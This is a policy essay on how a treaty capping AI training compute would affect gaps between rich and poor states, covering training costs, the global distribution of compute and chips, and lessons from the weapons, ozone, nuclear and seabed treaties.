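The lowest standard for sharing benefits is enough to meet basic needs. The committee similarly treats access to the applications of science that are critical to health as a core obligation. This standard would direct help to Niger rather than France, and the help needn't involve AI, since money for medicine may do more good than a free chatbot. Rich states without frontier AI, such as Norway, would also have a duty to help, because the duty depends on the ability to help rather than on who built the models.

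Sharing the gains fairly is more demanding, and who gets what depends heavily on how people define "fair". Suppose permitted AI earned $1 trillion a year in profits and the companies gave up a tenth of it. Divided equally among everyone alive, that would be about $12 each. If it all went to the one person in ten who lives on less than $3 a day, each would get about $120, or about 40 days' income. If it were divided according to what people had contributed, much of it would go back to engineers in California. The argument from luck supports giving most to the poorest, while the argument from shared knowledge supports giving at least some weight to contribution.

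Equal access could mean that everyone is allowed to use the same models at the same price. That would cost the leading states little, but the two billion people without an internet connection would get nothing from it. Equal access could also mean that everyone is able to use the models in practice, which would require electricity, networks and training and cost far more than anything in the draft treaties. If it meant an equal chance to develop the most capable models, it would conflict with any ceiling low enough to stop newcomers.

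A restrictive treaty creates a narrower obligation than any of these. The leading states must replace what the treaty took away, which for most members means dependable access, on fair terms, to models they are no longer allowed to train. A government that had accepted the training ceiling could then object if Washington cut off its hospitals' access during a trade dispute. Niger would gain less from this guarantee than Brazil because it has fewer hospitals that could use the models. Niger's larger claim would still be the one it had before the treaty.

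## Whether a limit on AI training narrows or preserves the gap between states

A training ceiling can deprive a state of the chance to catch up only if the state had that chance to begin with. Supporters of a low ceiling can argue that the leading states are pulling away and that a limit would at least stop them from getting further ahead. Critics can reply that followers often catch up eventually, and that a limit would prevent this.

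People who disagree about whether a limit on training narrows or preserves the gap between states are partly arguing about different gaps. The United States is ahead of Brazil in the best AI model its people can use, the best model its companies can train, how much AI it can run at once, and how much of the chip industry it controls. A training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would greatly narrow the gap in new training runs, but would tend to keep the gap in usable models as it is. By itself, it would do little to change the gaps in running AI or making chips.

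### What a run at the ceiling costs

One H100 would need about 280,000 hours for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost between $560,000 and $830,000. A thousand rented chips would finish it in 12 days.

The assumed rent is plausible. By Scher and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, or about 90 cents an hour over four years of constant use, before electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. The estimate is similar for newer chips. Scher and colleagues price past training runs using October 2025 rents for Nvidia's B200, also assuming that the chips run at half of their top 8-bit speed. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, count a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the run would need about 110,000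 B200-hours. Even at $8 an hour, that would cost less than $900,000.

An inexperienced team that ran its chips at only an eighth of their top speed would need four times as many hours, which would cost $2.2 million to $3.3 million. It would also have to pay for data, salaries, test runs and probably a failed attempt or two. Most governments could afford several times that, so the price of one run would not keep Brazil or Kenya from reaching the ceiling.

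Money matters far more without a ceiling. According to Epoch AI, which collects data on the AI industry, the largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $280 million to $420 million at the same rents. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Hardly any country can keep pace. The United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute as of August 2026, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that uses Epoch AI's database of notable models.

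A low limit would end this contest over size, at least for new training runs. Companies in California and São Paulo could both train up to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A higher limit would be less equal in practice. One run at 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $560 million to $830 million, so everyone would be allowed to train at that scale but only a few could afford to. Brazil might still prefer the higher limit because it could eventually reach that scale, but American companies would get there first.

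### Why runs of the same size would still be unequal

A ceiling on the size of training runs doesn't limit their number, so it favours whoever has the most chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They think the chips now operating there are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

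At half its top speed, Horinger could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity, so it could finish one every 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred a day.

Developers learn a good deal by training a model repeatedly with different data and settings. A Brazilian team with a thousand rented chips would get a result every 12 days, while the owner of Colossus 2 could get results much faster. Miotti's draft would let the owner use this advantage freely. MIRI's draft requires permission and approved methods for each run above 10²² FLOP, which would make extra chips less useful, although inspectors would have to decide how many nearly identical runs to allow.

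In most countries, skilled people would be harder to find than chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research their draft restricts. Some of those who had to give up their work at the leading companies might take jobs in Brazil or India. They could not use prohibited methods there, but they would know how to prepare data and keep a large training run from failing.

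The leaders could also use their old models to train new ones. An American company could have a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP write exercises for a new model, grade its answers and correct the training code. The new model might then be much better than a Brazilian one of the same size. The Brazilian developer could do the same with a downloaded model, or with an American one if the owner allowed it. For newcomers to benefit fully from the ceiling, a treaty would therefore have to let them use existing models for training as well as for ordinary work.

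### How a delay could become permanent

At present, people in states without frontier AI don't wait very long for a free model as good as the leaders' current ones. In an October 2026 comparison of cybersecurity skills in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models had done six to seven months earlier. The delay may differ for other skills.

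Suppose a treaty takes effect today that sets the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on AI training for every state, with an exemption for old models. Without the treaty, a Kenyan hospital could expect to download a model as good as today's best closed ones by the middle of 2027. Training that model would almost certainly take more compute than the ceiling allows, so nobody could lawfully do it, and the hospital would keep using GLM-5.3. The gap would not grow, because the leaders would have stopped as well, but the hospital's half-year delay would last as long as the treaty did.

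The owners of the closed models could end the delay by publishing their weights, but they could not withdraw them afterward. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A government alarmed by this would be unlikely to want anyone to be able to download stronger models for free. Paid access would be safer, but it would leave the hospital dependent on the owner.

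Many people can't use even the models that are available. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but a count of countries includes places where hardly anyone does. Most people in low-income countries couldn't use even a free chatbot directly because they aren't online, and a training ceiling would not change that.

A limit on training might affect the price of using AI, however. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a clinic that spends $9,000 on AI this year would pay $1,000 for the same quality next year. Another Epoch AI report found that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history (summarised in Stewart, 2026,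 *The Epoch Brief*).

Part of this fall in prices comes from new, small models that can do what only large ones could before. A ceiling would block those that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI's research limits would prevent some of the others. The treaty could therefore hurt even a country that doesn't want to train AI, because the AI it buys would be more expensive than it would be without the treaty. Cheaper chips and competition between companies would still push prices down, though probably more slowly.

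### How much AI each state can run

Training one model at the ceiling is cheap, but running AI for a whole country is expensive. Huawei's Horinger data center has cost about $6.4 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and even that is small by American standards.

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new capacity at 78% in the first half of 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the country to have 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). Bessent has an interest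 in sounding confident, but the recent figures also show the American share rising.

Epoch AI derives these shares mainly from customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Smuggling makes the figure for China less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

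Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When researchers count compute by location, an Amazon data centre in India adds to India's share, although an American company decides who uses it. Countries outside the two frontier states therefore control less than the 18% of compute located there.

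*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts more than 4,400 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, about 369 in China and about 260 in the whole of Africa. This count is a poor measure of AI capacity because it makes China look weaker than Germany and gives xAI's Colossus 2 the same weight as an ordinary building full of web servers.

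Cai and Guan are more persuasive about the consequences. They argue that the concentration of computing power, capital and models divides developing countries from one another as well as from the leaders. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough of these resources to pursue their own policies, while Pacific island states depend heavily on rules written by others. They care less about a country's representation than about its ability to test models and get computing power, and a limit on training provides neither.

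A ceiling on training might even widen the gap in running AI. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 of the largest sites, three of them in China, have capacity equivalent to 12 million H100s, or about 27% of the world's AI compute. The world total is therefore equivalent to about 44 million H100s, which together could complete a training run at the ceiling in under half a minute. If nobody could do larger runs, nearly all the chips intended for training could run existing models instead, and most of those chips are in the United States.

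Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) using today's most capable models. If the number is 100 million and countries get the same shares of chips as they have since 2022, the United States would have 72 million agents, or one for every five people. China would have 10 million, or one for every 140 people, and the rest of the world would share 18 million, or one for every 360 people.

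A limit on training might leave chip owners without enough work for their chips at home. The price of renting chips would then fall, and a Kenyan company could run more AI for the same money. But it would still be using someone else's computers, and the US government could cut off its access.

The chips that leading states already own do not give them a permanent advantage in running AI, as long as the world's total computing capacity keeps growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all the capacity ever sold, so a country that starts buying now has missed less than it might seem. Newer chips are also better at running agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found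 that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would make past purchases matter much more. Without a cap, poorer countries could increase their shares of the world's chips, but so far their shares have mostly shrunk.

The draft's presumption in favour of chip sales between members could help China, which relies partly on smuggled chips because American export controls restrict what it can buy.

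### Making chips

Most followers are even further behind in making chips. Huawei is China's largest AI chip developer, yet Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can't get foreign memory, that figure could be about 1% by 2028, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory by then and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

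No treaty caused this gap, and a limit on training would not change it. If China is falling behind despite its engineers and money, Indonesia seems unlikely to build a competitive AI chip industry in the next few years under any rules. That weakens the claim that MIRI's limits on equipment would soon deprive Indonesia of much. The limits could matter more if the halt lasted several decades, long enough for a country to build a chip industry from nothing.

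Many countries also hold a small part of the supply chain without controlling it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 positions and record separately where companies have their headquarters and where they produce. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but Switzerland hosts production for only one. Vietnam hosts production for four, including chip assembly and testing, though local companies are linked to just one. If a treaty allowed existing factories to keep operating, Vietnam would keep the jobs, but a foreign owner might decide whether to expand and would probably take most of the profits.

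### Whether better methods would let followers catch up

Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, which helps anyone who can't afford a larger training run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the trend has continued, an equally good model would now take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the ceiling. At that rate, a model as good as Grok 4, released in July 2025, would fit under the ceiling by about spring 2031.

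Algorithmic progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Another invention like that could make it possible to train a model as capable as Grok 4 under the ceiling before 2030. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, so that followers get them later.

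Followers can catch up this way only if the treaty lets lawful models keep getting more capable, which both drafts are meant to prevent. If Miotti's ceiling fell by a factor of three each year to match improvements in methods, the best new model anyone could lawfully train would never improve. MIRI's restrictions on research would have a similar effect if they worked.

Suppose the leaders' best model took 500 times as much computation to train as a run at the ceiling, and Brazil can train up to the ceiling. The table shows the leaders' advantage three years later, measured in computation adjusted for better methods.

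| What happens over the three years | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|
| No treaty; the leaders' runs grow fivefold a year and Brazil's don't grow | 62,500 times |
| No treaty; Brazil's runs grow as fast as the leaders' | 500 times |
| The ceiling stays the same and methods improve threefold a year | About 19 times |
| The ceiling falls threefold a year as methods improve threefold | 500 times |
| The ceiling stays the same and research limits stop all progress | 500 times |

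A lead of 500 times doesn't make a model 500 times as useful, but the comparison shows where supporters and critics disagree. Supporters who expect the leaders to keep growing without a treaty will see even a freeze as a great improvement for Brazil. Critics can point to the third case, in which Brazil would have caught up considerably if the drafters had left research alone. But superintelligence is also most likely to become possible within the legal limit in that case, so Brazil's best chance of catching up under a ceiling carries the most risk for everyone.

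Limits on research would probably slow progress rather than stop it. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a quarter each year instead of the usual two thirds, Brazil would take about 22 years to match the leaders' old model, rather than just under six. MIRI's halt could last that long, so Brazil might catch up at about the time the leaders could train larger models again.

### What changes if the ban starts later

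Each year the treaty is delayed increases the advantage the leaders keep. If their training runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, their best model improves each year as much as if they had used 15 times the computation. A newcomer training at the treaty's fixed ceiling gets the better methods but not the larger run, so the leaders' advantage when the treaty begins grows from 500 times the newcomer's computation to 2,500 times after one year's delay and 12,500 times after two.

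People who use AI but don't train it might gain from a later treaty. If downloadable models stay about half a year behind the best closed ones, a treaty that began in 2029 would leave Kenya with much better free models than one that began now. A Kenyan official who thought the AI race was safe, and cared only about what hospitals could use, would have reason to prefer the later date. An official who wanted Kenyan companies to train competitive models, or who feared a catastrophe, would want the treaty sooner.

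A later start would also make the number of chips more important. Once a model can do much of a skilled worker's job, a country with enough chips to run a million copies has something like a million extra workers, while a country that can run only a thousand copies has about a thousand, even if both use the same model. A limit on training would not reduce this difference.

A late treaty might also have to limit the running of the most dangerous models. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive than limits on training, and would prefer a treaty to start before they become necessary.

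The effect on the gap would depend on the kind of limit. If governments shut down only the most dangerous models, the leading countries would lose their best ones and other countries would be less far behind. Drafters might instead cap the total computing power that each country could use to run AI. A cap proportional to each country's existing chips would preserve the American lead. An equal allowance per person would allot nearly 80% of the world's capacity to people outside the United States and China, who have about 18% now, but they would still have to buy the chips.

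## What earlier treaties promised poorer states and what they delivered

Poorer states would find chips easier to get if a treaty obliged the leading states to help, but how much easier would depend on what those states delivered. Governments have made similar promises in treaties on biological and chemical weapons, the ozone layer, nuclear energy and deep-sea mining. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries have received nearly $4 billion in help, but governments dropped their promise of deep-sea mining technology before anyone could use it.

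### Weapons bans that promised peaceful science

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are the closest precedents for an equal ban on superintelligence. Both ban all members from developing, making or keeping these weapons, including any they already had. The United States had to destroy its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons, which took until 2023. An AI treaty that let the leading AI states keep running their largest models would require less of them than these conventions required of states that had weapons.

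Both conventions also promise members help with the peaceful uses of biology and chemistry. Article X of the biological convention gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and members that are able to do so must cooperate in using biology to prevent disease. Members must also avoid hampering one another's economic development when they apply the convention. Much of this wording came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and non-aligned states pushed for stronger language during the 1971 negotiations. Article XI of the chemical convention is similar, and adds that members may not keep trade restrictions among themselves that conflict with the convention.

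Article X of the biological convention calls for the "fullest possible" exchange, but it is hard to say when a state has met that standard. A rich state that trains two Kenyan microbiologists and one that trains two thousand can both claim to be complying, and the convention has no body that could reject either claim. Since 2011, members have encouraged one another to report on what they do under Article X. The English text asked for these reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. By 2024, only 12 states, the European Union and one partnership of donors had reported.

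The chemical convention has done somewhat better because it has an organisation with staff, inspectors and a regular budget. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons trains chemists from developing countries and supports their laboratories, and in 2023 it opened a centre for research and training. This work is useful, but it falls far short of the free trade in chemicals and equipment that some members thought they had been promised.

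Most of the dispute is about exports. A vaccine institute in Havana and a secret weapons laboratory might both want the same fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. Since 1985, the Australia Group, made up mostly of rich exporting countries, has coordinated its members' export controls on such equipment and on certain chemicals and microbes. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have complained for years that these controls and American sanctions keep them from goods they need for health and industry, although they too have renounced the weapons. The exporting states answer that they don't block legitimate trade, and that the conventions also forbid them to help anyone make weapons. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because governments seldom publish the sales they refuse. India was long sceptical of the Australia Group but joined it in 2018, so a country's view of export controls may depend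 partly on how much it has to export.

Talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the biological convention collapsed in 2001. Members took up the matter again in 2022, but their decision commits them to rather little. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), they decided "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" for cooperation under Article X.

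Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had still not agreed on the mechanism by August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks in Geneva. India recalled that the trust fund was originally meant to draw on assessed contributions, which every member has to pay, but that negotiators had made contributions voluntary to win agreement. The Netherlands wanted the fund to accept money from donors that aren't parties to the convention, such as the European Union, and warned that if the EU couldn't pay, the Netherlands probably wouldn't either. The next day, the United States objected to letting such donors contribute. Delegates also spent days on refusals to export, and agreed on one paragraph only after rewriting it to refer to what earlier conferences had said. Some smaller delegations, often with just one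 person available, couldn't follow all the groups meeting at once.

Members had by then agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, but a single objection can block the rest. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the next session for 7 to 11 December 2026 on its page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and CBW Events expects the group's mandate to run out then. A successful session could give a promise from 1972 its first dedicated fund in 2027. If the session fails, the work could move to another forum, and individual delegates have already wondered whether that would be better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an option, which bans the use of biological weapons but has no equivalent of Article X.

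An AI ban would probably cause the same quarrel over exports, because the chips that run a hospital's model can also help train a forbidden one. A training ceiling would also limit peaceful science, which the weapons conventions don't. Cuba may make as much vaccine as it likes, whereas a ceiling would stop a large medical model along with a dangerous one. A poorer state would therefore give up more under a low ceiling than it did under the weapons conventions, and would have good reason to ask for a firmer promise than Article X.

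### Later deadlines and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It requires all members to eventually stop making and using CFCs, but developing countries got more time and outside funding to make the change.

*Article 5* of the protocol, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, let a developing country delay its first controls for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year. A country of 10 million people could use just under 3,000 tonnes a year, weighted by how much damage each substance does. It could increase its use during the delay to meet its own basic needs, as long as it stayed under the limit.

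When South Korea joined in 1992, it was using 0.62 kilograms per person, so under the rule it got no delay and had to pay into the fund for poorer members. It cut its use to 0.29 kilograms the next year and qualified in 1994, according to Jha and Hoffmann in *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a set of 1990s case studies for the UN's trade and development body. In return, South Korea accepted a recommendation that countries in its position not rely on the fund's money.

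Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol (text on the Ozone Secretariat's site) requires the Multilateral Fund to pay "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. An incremental cost is the extra cost of doing without the banned substance. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $2 million on new equipment anyway, and CFC-free equipment costs $2.6 million, the incremental cost is $600,000. Richer members contribute in proportion to their UN dues, and the money must be on top of their other aid.

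According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, the fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. Neither group can therefore spend the money alone. Lesotho currently chairs the committee, and the United States has one of the 14 votes.

Developing countries also have a remedy if the help doesn't arrive. Under Article 5, a country that has done everything practicable but can't comply because it lacks enough money or technology may notify the Secretariat. The other members then can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. Article X doesn't tie its promise to what poorer states must do in return.

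Between 1991 and 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which approved $4.49 billion for projects and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has supported more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, and those countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other substances. Countries have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, and in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Nearly half of that is left over from earlier years.

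The protocol now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), developing countries' production and use of HFCs began to fall in 2023, a year before the first limit on any of these countries took effect.

The Multilateral Fund's money went mainly to countries with a lot to phase out. The fund has approved about $3.7 billion for larger users and $350 million for countries that used very little. An AI fund that paid the cost of complying would likewise give Brazil far more than Niger.

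The fund deserves only part of the credit. Jha and Hoffmann report that Indian makers of insecticide sprays began switching before the protocol existed, because the substitutes were cheap. Thailand, which imported all its CFCs, joined in 1989 largely because members could not sell them to non-members. Its imports of the cleaning solvents used in electronics factories fell by almost 95% after 1993. Most of those factories made goods for export, and many belonged to foreign companies that already had the new equipment. The threat of losing supplies and customers probably influenced Thailand as much as the prospect of aid did.

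### The technology that India couldn't buy

The protocol was less successful at transferring technology. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A* obliges each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that developing countries quickly get the best substitutes, under "fair and most favourable conditions". India, which made its own CFCs, wanted to make the substitutes too, especially HFC-134a, a coolant for refrigerators and car air conditioning.

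A foreign producer quoted one Indian company $25 million for the technology, according to Jha and Hoffmann. It also suggested a joint venture with majority foreign ownership, or a deal that restricted exports from India. The company rejected both. One estimate was that an Indian firm should pay at most $8 million, and people in the industry lowered that to $2 million after the price of the chemical fell. A few firms controlled the patents and trade secrets, and they had little reason to create a competitor.

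The fund didn't solve this problem. It would pay Indian companies for closing CFC plants, but it had no rules yet for financing new plants to make the substitutes. Donors would support India's own research only if the government promised never to ask for money to buy the same technology. Two Indian companies instead hired a national laboratory to develop a process for making HFC-134a, without help from the fund.

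The switch from CFCs went smoothly where substitutes were cheap and unpatented, as in spray cans and most foams. Asthma inhalers were harder, because companies that imported the CFC-free technology found that it made an inhaler 10 to 15 times as expensive as the local one.

*Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), from the American environmental group IGSD, is more optimistic. It argues that patents have not historically stopped developing countries from expanding production, and that they had often expired by the time those countries had to switch. That is a fair point about long delays, but a later deadline helps only if the technology gets cheaper before then. The case studies found that most of the patent protection on HFC-134a would last beyond 2010, when India had to give up CFCs.

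AI companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents, and trade secrets don't expire. But a company can release a model's weights at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a chemical plant.

The larger difference between ozone and AI is that superintelligence may have no substitute. A refrigerator made without CFCs still keeps food cold, so Indian families gave up very little. But if superintelligence would have cured diseases that nothing else can, nothing could replace it. The ozone comparison fits a training ceiling better, because an existing model could do much of what the forbidden one would have done, if people in poorer countries could use it.

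Costs would also be harder to agree on for an AI fund. An engineer can price two sets of factory equipment, but there is no invoice for a Brazilian model that was never trained. The duties that come with a ban, such as moving chips into a monitored building, would be easier to price. The ozone fund has also been fairly cheap. Donors pledged less to it in 35 years than Huawei has spent on its data centre at Horinger. The $695 million for the next three years would buy about 22,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or about one two-thousandth of the world's AI computing capacity.

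### A right to peaceful nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five powers keep nuclear weapons, so it is not an equal ban. But its Article IV promises all members much the same as the weapons conventions do. It recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy peacefully, and members undertake to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

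The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also runs most of the technical cooperation. It has helped about 150 countries and territories to treat cancer, breed hardier crops, trace groundwater and control insects by releasing sterile males. In the early 2020s, its members set a target of around €90 million a year for the fund that pays for this. That averages about €600,000 per country, which is enough to train some doctors and buy equipment but far less than a power station costs. Contributions are voluntary, and developing countries have complained for decades that inspections have a guaranteed budget while cooperation doesn't.

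A state doesn't need to join the treaty to get this help, because the agency is older than the treaty and has its own membership. Pakistan, which never signed the treaty and has built nuclear weapons, regularly receives it. The help is therefore little reward for renouncing weapons, although cancer patients in Pakistan may be better off because it doesn't depend on the treaty.

The most serious dispute is about enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened the conditions for sales. Iran and other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty argue that these conditions restrict a right they already have. The exporters reply that Article IV of the treaty protects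 only peaceful uses, and that nobody has a right to buy a particular machine from a particular seller.

In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it gained access to the same market as states that had renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty. Poorer members of an AI ban could face something similar if the leading states later made a deal with a powerful country that had refused to join.

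Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system for AI partly modelled on the nuclear one. An international agency would both inspect and promote access to AI, and only states that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods on the suppliers' list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration would make an AI treaty easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier for the leading states to break their side of the bargain, since a country they refused would have almost no other suppliers.

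Nuclear technology is also easier to separate into safe and dangerous parts than AI is. A hospital can have a radiotherapy machine without any enrichment technology, but it may want the same chips as a company training an oversized model. If the hospital rented computing time in a monitored data centre, inspectors could check how it used that time.

### The deep seabed and the duty that vanished

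The strongest promise came in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which declared the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them. Engineers in the 1970s expected that companies would soon be collecting polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal that lie on parts of the ocean floor.

The Authority would receive payments from the miners and share the benefits, with particular attention to developing countries. It was also supposed to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Each applicant for a contract had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or developing countries. So that the reserved areas could be mined, the convention required contractors to make their technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial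 terms if it couldn't buy the equivalent on the open market. Contractors had a similar duty to developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved area.

The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany didn't sign it. Compulsory technology transfer was among their most important objections. They also objected to the payments, the limits on production and their lack of control over decisions. Some American critics thought the transfers would give adversaries equipment with military uses, such as submarine-hunting technology. UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer*, a page that sets out arguments for and against American membership, counters that the convention never required anyone to release information against their essential security interests.

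By the early 1990s, nearly all the states that had ratified the convention were developing countries, and most of the states that could mine the seabed had not joined. The developing countries conceded, and the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) rewrote the mining rules. Under it, the article on compulsory technology transfer "shall not apply", and members only have to promote technical and scientific cooperation, for instance through training. States were urged to apply the new rules provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the convention came into force, so the duty to transfer technology never operated.

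The concession brought in Germany, Britain, Japan and most other rich states, but the United States still hasn't joined. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but it has yet to adopt rules for commercial mining. Its council postponed them again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. No commercial mining has taken place under its contracts, so the Authority has had no profits to share. Contractors have trained some people from developing countries, but most of those countries have received little else.

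Now the United States may start mining without the Authority. *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) reported in September that the country planned to issue mining permits within months. By October, it had begun to license commercial recovery of nodules in the Pacific under its own law, according to *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026). More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now, mostly because of the damage it could do.

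Mathlouthi argues that the duty to prevent pollution binds the United States even outside the convention, because it is customary international law and doesn't depend on the convention's bargain over who gets the minerals. If that is right, a state that stays out still has to avoid harming others but doesn't have to share. This is an uncomfortable precedent for poorer states, because if the ban on superintelligence also became customary law, a leading state that left the treaty would still be bound by the ban but would no longer have to share the benefits of its permitted AI.

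In one respect, sharing should be easier with AI than with the seabed. AI companies already have models they can offer and revenue that governments can tax, whereas nobody had collected the seabed's nodules, and they still haven't produced profits. But the security objection to sharing is much stronger for AI. Few countries would have become a military threat by learning to collect nodules, while a large shipment of chips or a full account of the latest training methods could help someone build the superintelligence that the treaty forbids.

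### Why the ozone fund paid out

The Montreal Protocol is particularly good evidence because the same governments promised poorer states both money and technology when they amended it in 1990. They backed the promise of money with a fund, a scale that determines each donor's share and a definition of what the fund pays for. On technology, they promised only to take "every practicable step", and most of it belonged to private companies that had made no promise. India received money from the fund, but when it sought technology, at least in the 1990s, it was only quoted a price of $25 million.

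| Promise | Money | Duty | Recipients' votes | Substitutes for what states gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful biology (Article X) | Voluntary fund still under negotiation | "Fullest possible exchange" | Each member can block a decision | Peaceful biology stays lawful; some equipment needs an export licence |
| Peaceful chemistry (Article XI) | Small programmes from regular and voluntary funds | Similar to Article X | Seats in the governing bodies | Peaceful chemistry stays lawful; some goods need an export licence |
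| Ozone fund | Assessed contributions | Agreed incremental costs | Half the seats, and a majority of each group | Cheap and unpatented for many uses |
| Ozone technology | No separate fund | "Every practicable step" | None over the companies that own it | A few firms control some of the best |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | Voluntary contributions | Exchange as fully as possible | Seats on the IAEA's board | Medical and farming uses stay open; suppliers restrict enrichment |
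| Seabed mining | A share of future mining income | Compulsory transfer, dropped in 1994 | Yes, but groups of richer states can block decisions | Metals from mines on land |

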